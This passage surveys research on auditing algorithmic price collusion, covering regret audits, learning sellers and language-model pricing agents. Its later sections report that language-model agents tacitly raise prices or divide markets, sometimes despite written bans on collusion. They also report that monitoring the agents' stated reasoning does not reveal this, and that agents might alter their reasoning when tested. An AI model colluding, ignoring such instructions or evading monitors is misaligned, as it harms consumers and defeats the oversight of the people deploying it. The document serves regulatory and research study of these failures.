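The first seller in this example has private information about its buyers, but the weaker test can also fail without such information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm and the other manipulates it into charging high prices for a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers profit, and best-in-hindsight regret shrinks to zero for both.

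### What the auditor needs to know

To calculate regret, the auditor has to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In the standard simulation, this can be calculated from the demand formula, but a real auditor doesn't have that formula. The 2024 audit therefore requires sellers to randomise their prices. In every round, a seller must give each possible price a nonzero probability, draw its price from those probabilities, and log the probabilities, the price and the quantity sold.

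The auditor then gives extra weight to prices the seller rarely charges. If the seller charges a price with probability 2 percent and sells 0.6 units, the auditor enters 0.6/0.02 = 30 for that price in that round, and zero in every round with a different price. The entries correctly average 0.6 in the long run, but the auditor needs many of them because they jump between 0 and 30.

To allow for this, the test adds a margin of error to the estimated regret. If the smallest probability of any price stays at $\pi_{\min}$, the margin is

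$$\delta = k\,\bar p\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}$$

for *k* possible prices, a highest price of $\bar p$ and a confidence level of 1 − *α*. The seller passes only if its estimated regret plus *δ* is no more than twice the target set by the regulator.

This margin is very large for the standard market. With 15 prices, a 1 percent chance of each and 95 percent confidence, *δ* takes about 30 billion rounds to fall to 0.074, the regret at the monopoly price. A seller that changed its price every 15 minutes would need more than 800,000 years. Until then, honest sellers would fail along with colluding ones, since the test adds the same margin to both. The formula has to hold in any market, so a test designed for one market might need far less data. Hartline and colleagues list tests that need less data as a direction for future work.

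The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to use every price. Some sellers have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00, and many couldn't supply exact probabilities. Where data are missing, Hartline and colleagues assume the worst outcome for the seller that the data allow. They also suggest that if software learns slowly, the mix of prices it charged within a short period could be used in place of its probabilities.

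Even under this version, a seller that never experiments would have trouble proving its innocence. Suppose it always charges the competitive price of 1.473 and sells 0.471 units per round. If the auditor knows only that demand doesn't rise with price, it can't rule out that the seller would have sold just as much at 1.97 and doubled its profit. Nay and Gilligan had the same difficulty with players who never made mistakes.

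A second gap is in how the audit handles costs. The regulator needs only a range for the seller's cost, and the audit uses the cost in that range that gives the seller the least regret. The true cost in the table above is 1, but the last column shows that if the regulator's range extends to 1.35, two sellers charging 1.775 have no regret. If the range extends to 1.53, even the monopoly price would pass the audit.

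Hartline and colleagues found this problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers. Estimated regret was high when they used a narrow range of costs around the true cost and low when the range extended far above it. They conclude that a regulator may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry. A readable model of the seller wouldn't help, because a rule like "charge 1.775" doesn't reveal the seller's cost.

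### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices can arise without threats, even when both sellers try to maximise their own revenue. One seller uses a no-regret learner, an algorithm whose regret, measured against the best choice in hindsight, shrinks to zero over time. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution, so it never reacts to its rival.

A small example shows how this can keep prices high. Each buyer will pay up to 10 and buys from the cheaper seller, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. Prices are whole numbers and there are no costs, so competition would bring the price down to 1 or 2. In each round the second seller tosses a coin and charges either 5 or 10. The learner's best options are:

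| Learner's price | When it gets the buyer | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always | 4.00 |
| 5 | Always against 10, half the time against 5 | 3.75 |
| 9 | Only against 10 | 4.50 |
| 10 | Half the time against 10 | 2.50 |

The learner settles on a price of 9 and earns 4.50 per round on average. The second seller makes the sale whenever it charges 5, so it earns an average of 2.50. Buyers pay 7 on average.

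A readable model of the second seller would be "charge 5 or 10 at random". Once the first seller's learning has settled, its model would be "charge 9". Neither model contains a threat, and an impulse-response test on the frozen policies would find no reaction to a price cut. Both models leave out the fact that the first seller learned to charge 9 because the second sometimes charged 10.

The learner passes the regret audit, since 9 is its best price. The second seller fails badly, because it could have earned 8 per round by always charging 8 while the learner charged 9. But if it had done that, the learner would have moved to 7 and taken every buyer. The coin is therefore a much better choice than the audit suggests, and a better spread of prices would earn even more.

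Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one seller uses any no-regret learner and the second uses any policy that earns at least as much as random pricing, both earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue. The fraction they prove is small, but their numerical results suggest prices of at least 2/*e*, about 74 percent, of the monopoly price. If the learner meets the stricter standard of calibrated regret, the second seller can choose a fixed distribution of prices that leaves neither seller with a reason to switch to another algorithm.

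So an authority would find nothing wrong if it audited only the learner, but would catch the second seller if it audited both. Testing one seller at a time works here, provided the authority tests them all.

Prices usually fall when both sellers use ordinary learners. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this for a common class of no-regret learners in a market where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) extends the finding to several other learners and to linear and logit demand. In its experiments, lasting high prices were rare and occurred mainly when a few sellers ran identical copies of an algorithm called UCB, which favours prices that might still prove profitable.

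One explanation for the UCB result, from earlier work, is that two identical algorithms that use no randomness always try the same price at the same time, so neither learns what undercutting would earn. A readable model of one copy would describe that copy accurately, but the high prices depend on the other seller running the same program.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

A seller can also keep its price high without any information about its rival. Xu and Zhao (2024) study Q-learning sellers that remember no past prices, so each has one score per price, in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*. They prove that, in a class of markets where the lowest price wins, only the competitive outcome is stable in the long run if the sellers keep experimenting a little. If they don't experiment, two sellers can stay at any shared price forever.

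The market can take an extremely long time to become competitive, though. In simulations, the time needed grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose. The sellers undercut each other until low prices looked unprofitable, then both moved back up. Random experiments with low prices raised those prices' scores again, which undid much of the learning. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from experimenting with unprofitable prices, the market became competitive in a manageable time.

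Once such a seller stops learning, a readable model of it is just the single price it charges, such as 1.775. This is enough to rule out punishment, but it doesn't explain why the price stayed high, which depends on how the two sellers' scores changed together during training. The seller would still fail the regret audit, because it could earn more by undercutting.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that estimate demand by fitting a straight line to their own prices and sales. They call a seller oblivious if it leaves its rivals' prices out of the estimate and informed if it includes them. In one of their examples, a seller's average sales are

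$$2.5 - p_{\text{own}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{rival}}$$

The competitive price is about 1.56, and the price that maximises the two sellers' total revenue is about 2.08. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 alone loses 0.10 units of sales. If its rival also raises its price by 0.10, the seller loses only 0.06 units.

Suppose the two prices always moved together in the data. An oblivious seller would then estimate demand as 2.5 − 0.6*p* and conclude that its best price was 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08. This is exactly the collusive price, though the seller was only trying to maximise its own revenue. If the sellers experiment independently, the rival's price changes average out and each seller correctly estimates how its own price affects sales.

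In Wu and Zeevi's analysis, prices could settle at many different levels when sellers experimented with random prices less and less over time. Three simulated runs with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and somewhere in between. When the experiments continued at full strength, prices converged to the competitive level, but the sellers lost revenue because of the random pricing.

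After learning stops, a readable model of an oblivious seller would again be a fixed price. A model of the learning process would be the rule "fit a line to past sales and charge the best price on that line". This rule would correctly show that the seller doesn't react to its rival, but it wouldn't show that the rival's past prices had distorted the line. An auditor could detect the distortion only by comparing both sellers' price histories.

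The regret audit needs less information. When both sellers charge 2.08, each earns about 2.60 per round, but either could have earned 2.78 by charging 1.67. The random pricing that the 2024 audit requires might prevent the problem, because it resembles the lasting experimentation that lowered prices in Wu and Zeevi's model.

Firms also have a reason to stop being oblivious, because in the same model an informed seller earns more than an oblivious one. The only stable outcome is for every seller to become informed, which leads to competitive prices. High prices of this kind may therefore be most likely to last where firms can't easily see what their rivals charge.

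### Two coins that always land alike

In the cases so far, testing every seller's regret would reveal a problem even if a readable model of one seller didn't. Shared randomness is harder to detect this way. If two fair coins always land alike, each still comes up heads half the time in no particular order, so no test of one coin can reveal the link. A few tosses of the pair are enough to reveal it, because two independent coins would match ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts.

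Agents linked in this way are an exception to the rule that exact separate surrogates reproduce joint behaviour. Suppose two robots often meet at a narrow doorway. A robot that goes through alone gets a reward of 1, a robot that waits gets 0, and both get −10 if they collide. The robots share a coin toss, and the first goes through if it lands heads, the second if it lands tails.

An analyst who doesn't know about the coin would model each robot as "go half the time". Each model goes as often as the real robot, but if the analyst runs the two models together, they collide in a quarter of their encounters, while the real robots never do. Adding the coin to the inputs solves the problem, because the rules become "go on heads" and "go on tails", but the analyst can do this only if they know what the robots share.

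The robots' arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\mid a_i]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\mid a_i]$$

Here $u_i$ is player *i*'s reward, $a_i$ is the action it was told to take, $a_i'$ is any other action, and $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. If a robot is told to go, the other will wait, so going earns 1 instead of 0. A robot told to wait would crash if it went.

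Correlated equilibrium is closely related to the regret audit. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their record of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium, even without a mediator. The audit therefore allows sellers' prices to be correlated. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher during the week, so their prices rise and fall together without collusion.

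Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether learners can avoid creating such links. They measure the value of shared information by comparing a player's reward with the best it could earn by always taking the same action. Each robot at the doorway earns 0.5 per encounter on average. It would earn 0 by always waiting and −4.5 by always going, so the shared coin is worth 0.5 to it.

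Hartline and colleagues prove that in some games, a learner with vanishing calibrated regret can't avoid creating valuable information when it plays against any of a broad class of other learners. The players don't need a shared coin to link their actions, because their responses to one another create the link. Hartline and colleagues argue that laws requiring pricing algorithms to be independent, including recent ones in California and New York, therefore conflict with competitive learning.

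The theorem doesn't show that this happens in every market. In the simple duopolies where low calibrated regret leads to a single competitive price, the sellers end up with no valuable shared information, because each could do just as well by always charging that price. The legal argument is stronger for more complicated markets, but someone would still have to show that real markets resemble the games in the proof.

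### Copies of one language model

Two firms might unknowingly share a source of randomness if their agents run on the same language model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that bidders can profit from a link between their bids even when each bidder's own record is statistically identical to a competitive bidder's. They also argue that a regret audit could clear such bidders if honest bids are already noisy, but they support this mainly with simulations and leave the general claim as a conjecture.

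To test whether ordinary language models are linked in this way, the researchers gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, making 60 agents. The agents bid in simulated auctions for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The researchers then removed the part of each bid that they could predict from six facts about the item for sale, and measured the correlation between the remainders.

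At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was +0.053 (95 percent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two agents running on the same model and +0.0001 between agents running on different models. The average varied from −0.05 to +0.17 between developers, so the link wasn't universal. At temperatures of 0.6 and above, the average was close to zero.

With a correlation of 0.053, one agent's remainder accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in the other's. Over 200 rounds, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.07 in a single pair, so the link is detectable only by averaging over many pairs.

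The result also depends on what the auditor knows. When the researchers removed the effects of only two of the six facts, the correlations rose to +0.110 for the same model and +0.023 for different models. Some of this apparent coordination was just a shared response to the four omitted facts.

A readable model of one agent would miss the correlation between the agents, because it would either drop the behaviour its rules don't explain or replace it with random noise. If the analyst ran two such models together, each would draw its own noise, and the correlation would disappear.

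Testing pairs of bidders has the opposite problem, because the behaviour of honest bidders can be correlated too. Xu and colleagues analysed 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which 39 bidders competed to assemble blocks of transactions. After removing pairs that appeared to share an operator, they found that a test would need a correlation threshold between +0.50 and +0.81 to flag only 5 percent of the remaining pairs. A test with such a threshold would not flag a correlation of +0.053.

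More data barely lowered the threshold, which is the correlation that only 5 percent of real pairs exceeded. With about 30 times as many rounds for the same 55 pairs of bidders, it fell from 0.910 to 0.893, while the correlation expected from chance fell from 0.153 to 0.028. The remaining pairs are assumed to be honest, but nobody has verified this. If some were colluding, the threshold is too high. These bidders also don't use language models, so the two parts of the study don't show what threshold would suit language-model agents.

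Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove collusion. In one day of the Ethereum data, grouping 40 bidding identities by their known operators left 23 separate bidders. This raised the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration that runs from near 0 to 1, from 0.066 to 0.228. The same approach could show how many sellers in a market rely on one model, but not whether this had affected prices.

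### Who is responsible for the settings?

Designers have to choose a learning algorithm's settings, such as how fast it learns and how often it experiments. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that strong collusion happens only if the designers choose these settings jointly. They regard this joint choice as explicit collusion between the designers, even if the algorithms never communicate.

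To support this, they modelled the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each chose a learning rate, an experimentation rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning seller, with ten possible values for each. This gave 1,000 choices per designer and a million combinations. The researchers ran each combination 40 times in a simple market for 40,000 rounds, and scored the designers on average profit, including profit lost while learning.

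In the game's only equilibrium, both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an experimentation rate of 0.278, so their sellers picked a random price in more than a quarter of rounds. Prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The combinations that were best for the two designers together gave their sellers different settings, and neither designer would have chosen them alone.

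This is good evidence that the settings in earlier simulations were not always in each firm's own interest. But the designers could choose only fixed experimentation rates, while Calvano and colleagues used a rate that shrinks over time. The game also made sellers bear the cost of learning, most of which a firm could avoid by training its software in a simulation. Two firms might also end up with the same settings without any agreement, by buying from the same supplier or keeping the defaults.

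Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, did let sellers train in advance. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the standard type of market and grouped the 1,000 resulting policies by how well each cooperated with its training partner and resisted exploitation. Each firm then chose a group and a learning rate, received a random policy from that group, and played against a seller it hadn't trained with. The main games lasted 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

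When both firms had a unit cost of 1, collusion could be a sensible choice for each firm separately. In one equilibrium, both chose collusive policies that adapted quickly, with a profit index of about 70 percent. In another, they chose at random among several groups and learning rates, with an index of about 50 percent. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 80 percent. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the trained pairs relied on credible threats, meaning punishments worth carrying out.

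Changing the firms' costs weakened the result. With one cost at 1 and the other at 0.8, collusion largely disappeared because the lower-cost firm did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion remained high with even more unequal costs, but their sellers had identical settings and trained together. When both costs were 0.8, one of the equilibria in the new study consisted of policies that colluded very little.

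The two studies disagree about whether firms need to coordinate their choices, but they also give the firms different options. In Carissimo and colleagues' study, designers start with untrained software, while in Luo and colleagues' study, firms choose from policies already trained with a partner that used the same settings. The second situation doesn't require an agreement, because a firm could train its software against a copy of itself without consulting anyone, but the other firm must have prepared its software in a compatible way.

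Carissimo and colleagues propose checking whether two sellers' prices resemble those in their equilibrium, which are noisy, similar and close to the bottom of the price range. This would be a poor test of collusion in general, because two sellers that steadily charged the competitive price would fail it for having no noise in their prices.

A regulator could learn more by asking each firm what it trained its software against and which alternatives it considered. The regulator can't get this information from a readable model of the finished policy. Even a complete answer from one firm wouldn't show whether its choice was competitive, because that depends on what the other firm chose.

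## Can readable models expose coordination among language-model agents?

A firm can also have a language model set its prices. The model takes a description of the market and its recent results as input and outputs a price. Nobody can write out such an agent's policy as a table, so readable models have to be built from its recorded play or its answers to staged situations. In simulations, these agents often charge high prices or divide a market between them. It is less clear how they do this, because most of the experiments measured outcomes and did not test how the agents respond to one another.

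### A policy that depends on text

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a version of the standard pricing simulation with four sellers, each controlled by a language model. Every round, each agent received a table of all four sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 20 rounds. It also received a plan and an insight, two notes of at most 40 words that it had written the round before. It replied with a price and two new notes.

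Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define the policy of such an agent as a rule that turns its whole history into a probability for each action. The number of histories is enormous. In Lee's market, prices ran from 0 to 5 and the table showed them to the nearest cent, so there were 501 possible prices. Twenty rounds of four prices allow

$$501^{80} \approx 10^{216}$$

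different tables, even before counting the notes. The standard simulation with two Q-learning sellers has 225 states.

The notes an agent writes are also part of its state. Two agents could see identical prices and act differently because they had written different plans, and an auditor with only the price record wouldn't know why. A surrogate needs some substitute for the notes, such as the modes of an automaton.

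Random answers also change what fidelity means. Suppose an agent cuts its price 22 percent of the time in some situation. A surrogate that always predicted "no cut" would match the agent 78 percent of the time, more often than the agent would match itself if asked twice ($0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 0.66$, or 66 percent). Comparing predicted and observed frequencies is better, but it takes many queries. If the agent cut its price in 22 of 100 queries, the auditor would know only that the rate was probably between 14 and 30 percent.

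An auditor also can't be sure that the policy is frozen, since the company that provides a model can change it. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. The results were similar for ten of the eleven combinations of models, but for the other the average profit index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. This may be chance, but Lee couldn't rule out a change in one of the models.

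As with simpler agents, if each agent's separate surrogate were exact, together they would reproduce all the joint behaviour except the small correlation between copies of one model. But no readable surrogate will be exact over $10^{216}$ histories.

### High prices and divided markets

In the first well-known experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the standard market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). According to Lee, prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the agents couldn't communicate and their instructions didn't mention coordination. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose. The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their plans.

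The consultancy Keystone failed to reproduce this result with later models. In the company blog post *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o3-mini eight times each for 3,000 rounds. Prices fell to the competitive level within 500 to 700 rounds with o3-mini, but took longer with GPT-4o and sometimes hadn't reached that level by the end.

Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are less likely to keep prices high. But they changed both the models and the length of the runs, so either could explain the difference. GPT-4o also found the best price in only 33 percent of tests without a competitor, which makes it a poor subject for a test of collusion. And even if prices eventually fall, a market where prices change once a day would take more than a year to complete 500 rounds.

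Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that could each make two products. The firms chose quantities, and the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main setting, the first firm could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the second firm had the opposite costs. The formula gives these benchmarks for a single round:

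| Outcome | Price of each product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both products | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | 70 | 1,800 |
| One firm also makes 20 units of the other's product | 70 and 60 | 2,000 for that firm, 1,200 for its rival |

The earliest version of the experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and later versions used models from 2025. In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73 percent of its competitive level. It would have been 67 percent under an exact monopoly in each product.

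Lin and colleagues report that firms did not return to a market they had left, even though returning would have been profitable in the short term. The table supports the claim about short-term profit, since a firm that returned for one round would earn about 11 percent more. The researchers infer that the agents expected retaliation, but they never forced a firm to return, so nobody knows whether its rival would have retaliated.

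The instructions may also have contributed. They said that making none of a product could be justified if this raised profits, which is a fairly strong hint to leave a market. But they also recommended trying changes of 15 to 20 units, and a firm that did so in the market it had left would have found the extra profit.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under ordinary competition. The average across 90 runs was 3.10, and half of the runs scored 4. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions lowered the average only to 3.02. In pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the ban. An auditor therefore can't use an agent's written instructions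 as a readable model of what it does.

### Markets that mix different models

Most of these experiments gave every firm the same model. In the new market-division runs, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also paired models from different companies and found no large difference overall from same-model pairs. The average scores were 2.80 to 3.20 for the three same-model pairs and 2.93 to 3.60 for the three mixed pairs. The highest average came from pairing GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 2.93 and 2.80 respectively when paired with copies of themselves. With 15 runs per pair, chance could explain some of these differences.

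Lee tested mixtures more thoroughly, using the cheapest models from four companies, set to minimum reasoning. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee counted a market as settled if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 rounds.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of their same-model markets | Settled runs |
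|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | | 19 of 20 |
| Claude | 0.79 | | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

Results from the same-model markets did not predict results from the mixed ones. Gemini and Claude together came closer to the monopoly profit than either did in its same-model market, while the market with all four models was close to competitive on average. In Lee's main test, none of the differences from the same-model average remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one result.

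Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that such group effects can't be predicted from any single agent in isolation. Lee's results don't establish this. They show that a model's behaviour among its own copies is a poor guide to what happens in a mixed market, but the outcome might still be predictable from a complete description of how each model responds to every history.

The GPT sellers' average price was 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that it drove away customers. Their negative score is therefore not evidence that they competed. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini markets, where all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. At that price each seller earned about 0.03 per round, less than half of the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned about 0.54 in a round by cutting its price to 1.80. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative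 equilibrium, but it looks more like a failure to experiment.

In the mixed markets, the seller that kept prices up often did not benefit the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. DeepSeek's index was only 0.24 when it competed against copies of itself. An investigator who looked for the seller with the highest price in this market would find the one that gained less.

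### Fitting simple rules to recorded play

Lee also measured how each language model set prices, and these measurements come close to a readable model. An undercut here means a rival's price is at least one cent lower when it wasn't lower before.

| Model | Average opening price | Cuts after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cuts after an undercut, rounds 31–200 | Rounds with any price change, 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
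| Gemini | 3.00 | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 63% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 23% | 30% | 23% |

For Gemini, these numbers amount to a rule such as "open at 3.00, respond to about half of undercuts at first, then mostly hold". Lee also fitted a straight line relating each price change to the gap between the seller's price and its cheapest rival's. If the gap widened by 0.20, a Gemini seller's next price would be about 0.08 lower in the first 30 rounds, but only about 0.01 lower after that.

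Lee uses these patterns to explain the mixed markets. Gemini starts with a high price and soon stops adjusting it, so its markets settle at a high price. The opening price can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average but ended with much lower prices in its own markets. DeepSeek's stronger tendency to keep cutting prices probably matters too.

Lee's description of Gemini and Claude as refusing to retaliate in the later rounds may be too strong. Gemini raised or cut its price in only 8 percent of those rounds, but cut it after 22 percent of undercuts. This could be weak retaliation, or undercuts may have happened mostly in markets that hadn't settled, where prices were changing anyway. We can't tell which from the recorded play because no experimenter controlled when the undercuts took place.

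These rules also need to be tested on unseen play, as Nay and Gilligan tested their automaton model of human players, but Lee reports no such test.

A more demanding test would check whether rules fitted to each model separately can predict how the models behave together. The analyst would fit each rule using only that model's same-model markets, then simulate a market using the Gemini and DeepSeek rules together. A score of about 0.73 would mean the rules had predicted the mixed result, while about 0.48 would mean they had missed something about how the two models interact. Lee's table can't be used for this test because it combines all the markets, including the mixed ones.

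### Comparing behaviour with stated reasons

Language-model agents can also explain their choices in words. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared these explanations with what the agents did. They ran nine language models in markets with two sellers for 300 rounds, and eight of them in markets with three. All sellers in a market used the same model, and each wrote out its reasoning before choosing a price.

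The researchers drew two causal graphs for the two-seller markets. Each arrow runs from one quantity to another that it influences, such as from the rival's price to the seller's own price.

Lee and Park drew the stated graph by having a separate language model read each agent's reasoning and list its causal claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least five of the 300 rounds. They checked 40 samples of reasoning by hand and found that 87 percent of the listed claims were in the text, and that the model had listed 93 percent of the claims in the text.

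The behavioural graph came from two statistical tests of the recorded play. The simpler one, Granger causality, asks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another. For a seller's own price *p* and its rival's price *r*, the full prediction is

$$p_t = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\beta_k\,p_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\gamma_k\,r_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

where *L* is the number of past rounds included, up to five, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The test compares this with a prediction that leaves out the rival's prices. If including them reduces the error by more than chance would explain, the graph gets an arrow from the rival's price to the seller's price.

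This can mislead when something else drives both series. If one seller follows a leader after one round and another follows after two, the faster follower's price will help predict the slower one's even if the two followers ignore each other. The second test, PCMCI+, is designed to remove such links. It first picks out the past values that seem to matter for each series, then tests every link again while holding those values fixed. It can also find links within a single round, and one version detects nonlinear relationships. Lee and Park included an arrow if either test found a link.

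They then compared the graphs on the seller's own price, its rival's price, its own sales and its own profit. GPT-5's stated and behavioural graphs shared 92 percent of the links that appeared in either one, and 94 percent of the shared links pointed the same way. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72 and 54 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index, 0.98, but GPT-5's was also well above zero, at 0.56. Across the nine models, the correlation between the profit index and the overall agreement of the graphs was −0.30. This is not statistically significant, because with so few models the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction.

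Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's stated reasoning is not enough on its own to detect collusion.

A close match between the graphs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the arrows describe the market and have little to do with the seller's policy. Profit depends on price and sales in any market, so an agent can score well by explaining basic economics. Only the arrows that point to the seller's own price show how the seller chooses it.

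The behavioural graph can also miss coordination between sellers whose prices have stopped changing. In one three-seller run, the tests found all six possible links between GPT-5 sellers, but only one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers. In a representative price history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a price close to the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there, while GPT-5 went through a price war and recovered. Granger causality tests need price variation to detect links, so a cartel with perfectly stable prices would produce an empty graph. The one link between Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers might also be a false positive, since six tests at the 5 percent level have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one when there are no real links.

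Lee and Park's published benchmark profits also don't match their stated demand formula. They give 0.183 at the competitive price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, but the formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. If their simulations followed the formula, two sellers at the competitive price would score 0.30 on their index instead of zero. Using the corrected profits would then lower GPT-5's two-seller score from 0.56 to about 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to about 0.79, both still above the competitive level.

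In the three-seller GPT-5 run where all six links matched, the published agreement score is 0.682, although the paper's formula gives 1. The comparison of individual links is therefore more reliable than the three-seller scores.

### Coordination that no pair of agents reveals

The tests so far compare one agent with another, but a group can coordinate in ways that can't be detected by looking at pairs. According to Lee, Riedl (2025) measured this higher-order coordination in groups of language models and found that the agents' instructions affected it even when they couldn't communicate.

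Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1. The first two choose at random, and the third chooses whatever makes the total even. Any two agents' choices seem unrelated, but the first two choices together determine the third.

Mutual information measures such links. It is the average amount that knowing *X* tells us about *Y*, in bits:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

In the example, neither the first agent's choice nor the second's carries any information about the third's on its own, but together they carry one bit, which is enough to determine a choice between 0 and 1. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information that appears only in the combination. A rule for the third agent would reveal the pattern if it took both other choices as inputs, but a separate model of that agent without those inputs would describe its choice as random, with 0 and 1 equally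 likely.

When data is limited, chance also produces apparent information. Three agents with ten possible prices each have 1,000 price combinations, so a record of 200 rounds leaves most of them unobserved and makes the others look significant. One way to correct for this is to shuffle the data by replacing the third agent's record with its record from another run. This breaks any link between that agent and the other two but keeps each agent's own habits. The analyst repeats this many times and checks whether the real group has more information than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

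The result depends on how the analyst shuffles the data. If every agent starts with a high price and gradually lowers it, shuffling the order of the rounds would destroy this shared trend, and the real data would look coordinated by comparison. Swapping whole runs keeps the trend. Even then, synergy shows only that the agents' actions are linked, not that the link raises prices.

### Which of the earlier tests still work

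Forced deviations are easy to adapt to language-model agents. The analyst copies a saved history, changes one seller's latest price in the copy, and lets the agents continue from both versions. Because the agents' answers are random, the analyst has to repeat this and compare the averages. Distinguishing a 22 percent chance of a price cut from an 8 percent chance would take roughly 100 repetitions of each version. The deviations should include price rises, since Q-learning sellers cut their prices after those too.

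The pricing and market-division experiments above did not do this. Lee recorded undercuts that happened naturally. Lee and Park propose testing agents with hypothetical actions by competitors but did not run such a test, and they warn that an agent might adapt its reasoning if it noticed the test. For the market-division agents, a suitable test would be to make one firm produce 20 units in the market it had left, then see whether its rival expanded into the other market.

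Scripted opponents should work just as well, because a language-model agent sees only its rival's prices, not how they are set. A rival that always charges the monopoly price would show whether the agent takes advantage of it, and one that copies the agent's last price would show whether the agent learns to keep its price high.

Rematching takes more care here because an agent's notes and price history hold part of what it has learned. Lee's mixed markets tested different models together, but every agent started with no history, so they did not test whether coordination survived a change of partner. An analyst could test that by pairing a seller from one settled market with a seller from another and letting both keep their notes. The price history is harder to carry over because each seller has a different one. Running the test once keeping the old histories as well, and once with only the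 notes, would show how much each contributes.

An analyst can still calculate regret in a simulation, where the demand formula is known. For the four Gemini sellers at 3.00, this would have shown immediately that each was giving up most of the profit it could have made. The analyst can't compute the exact best response, because that requires calculating a value for every state. The best available substitute is to train an opponent against the agent, as *MAVIPER* did with its adversary, but the trained opponent might not find the most profitable plan.

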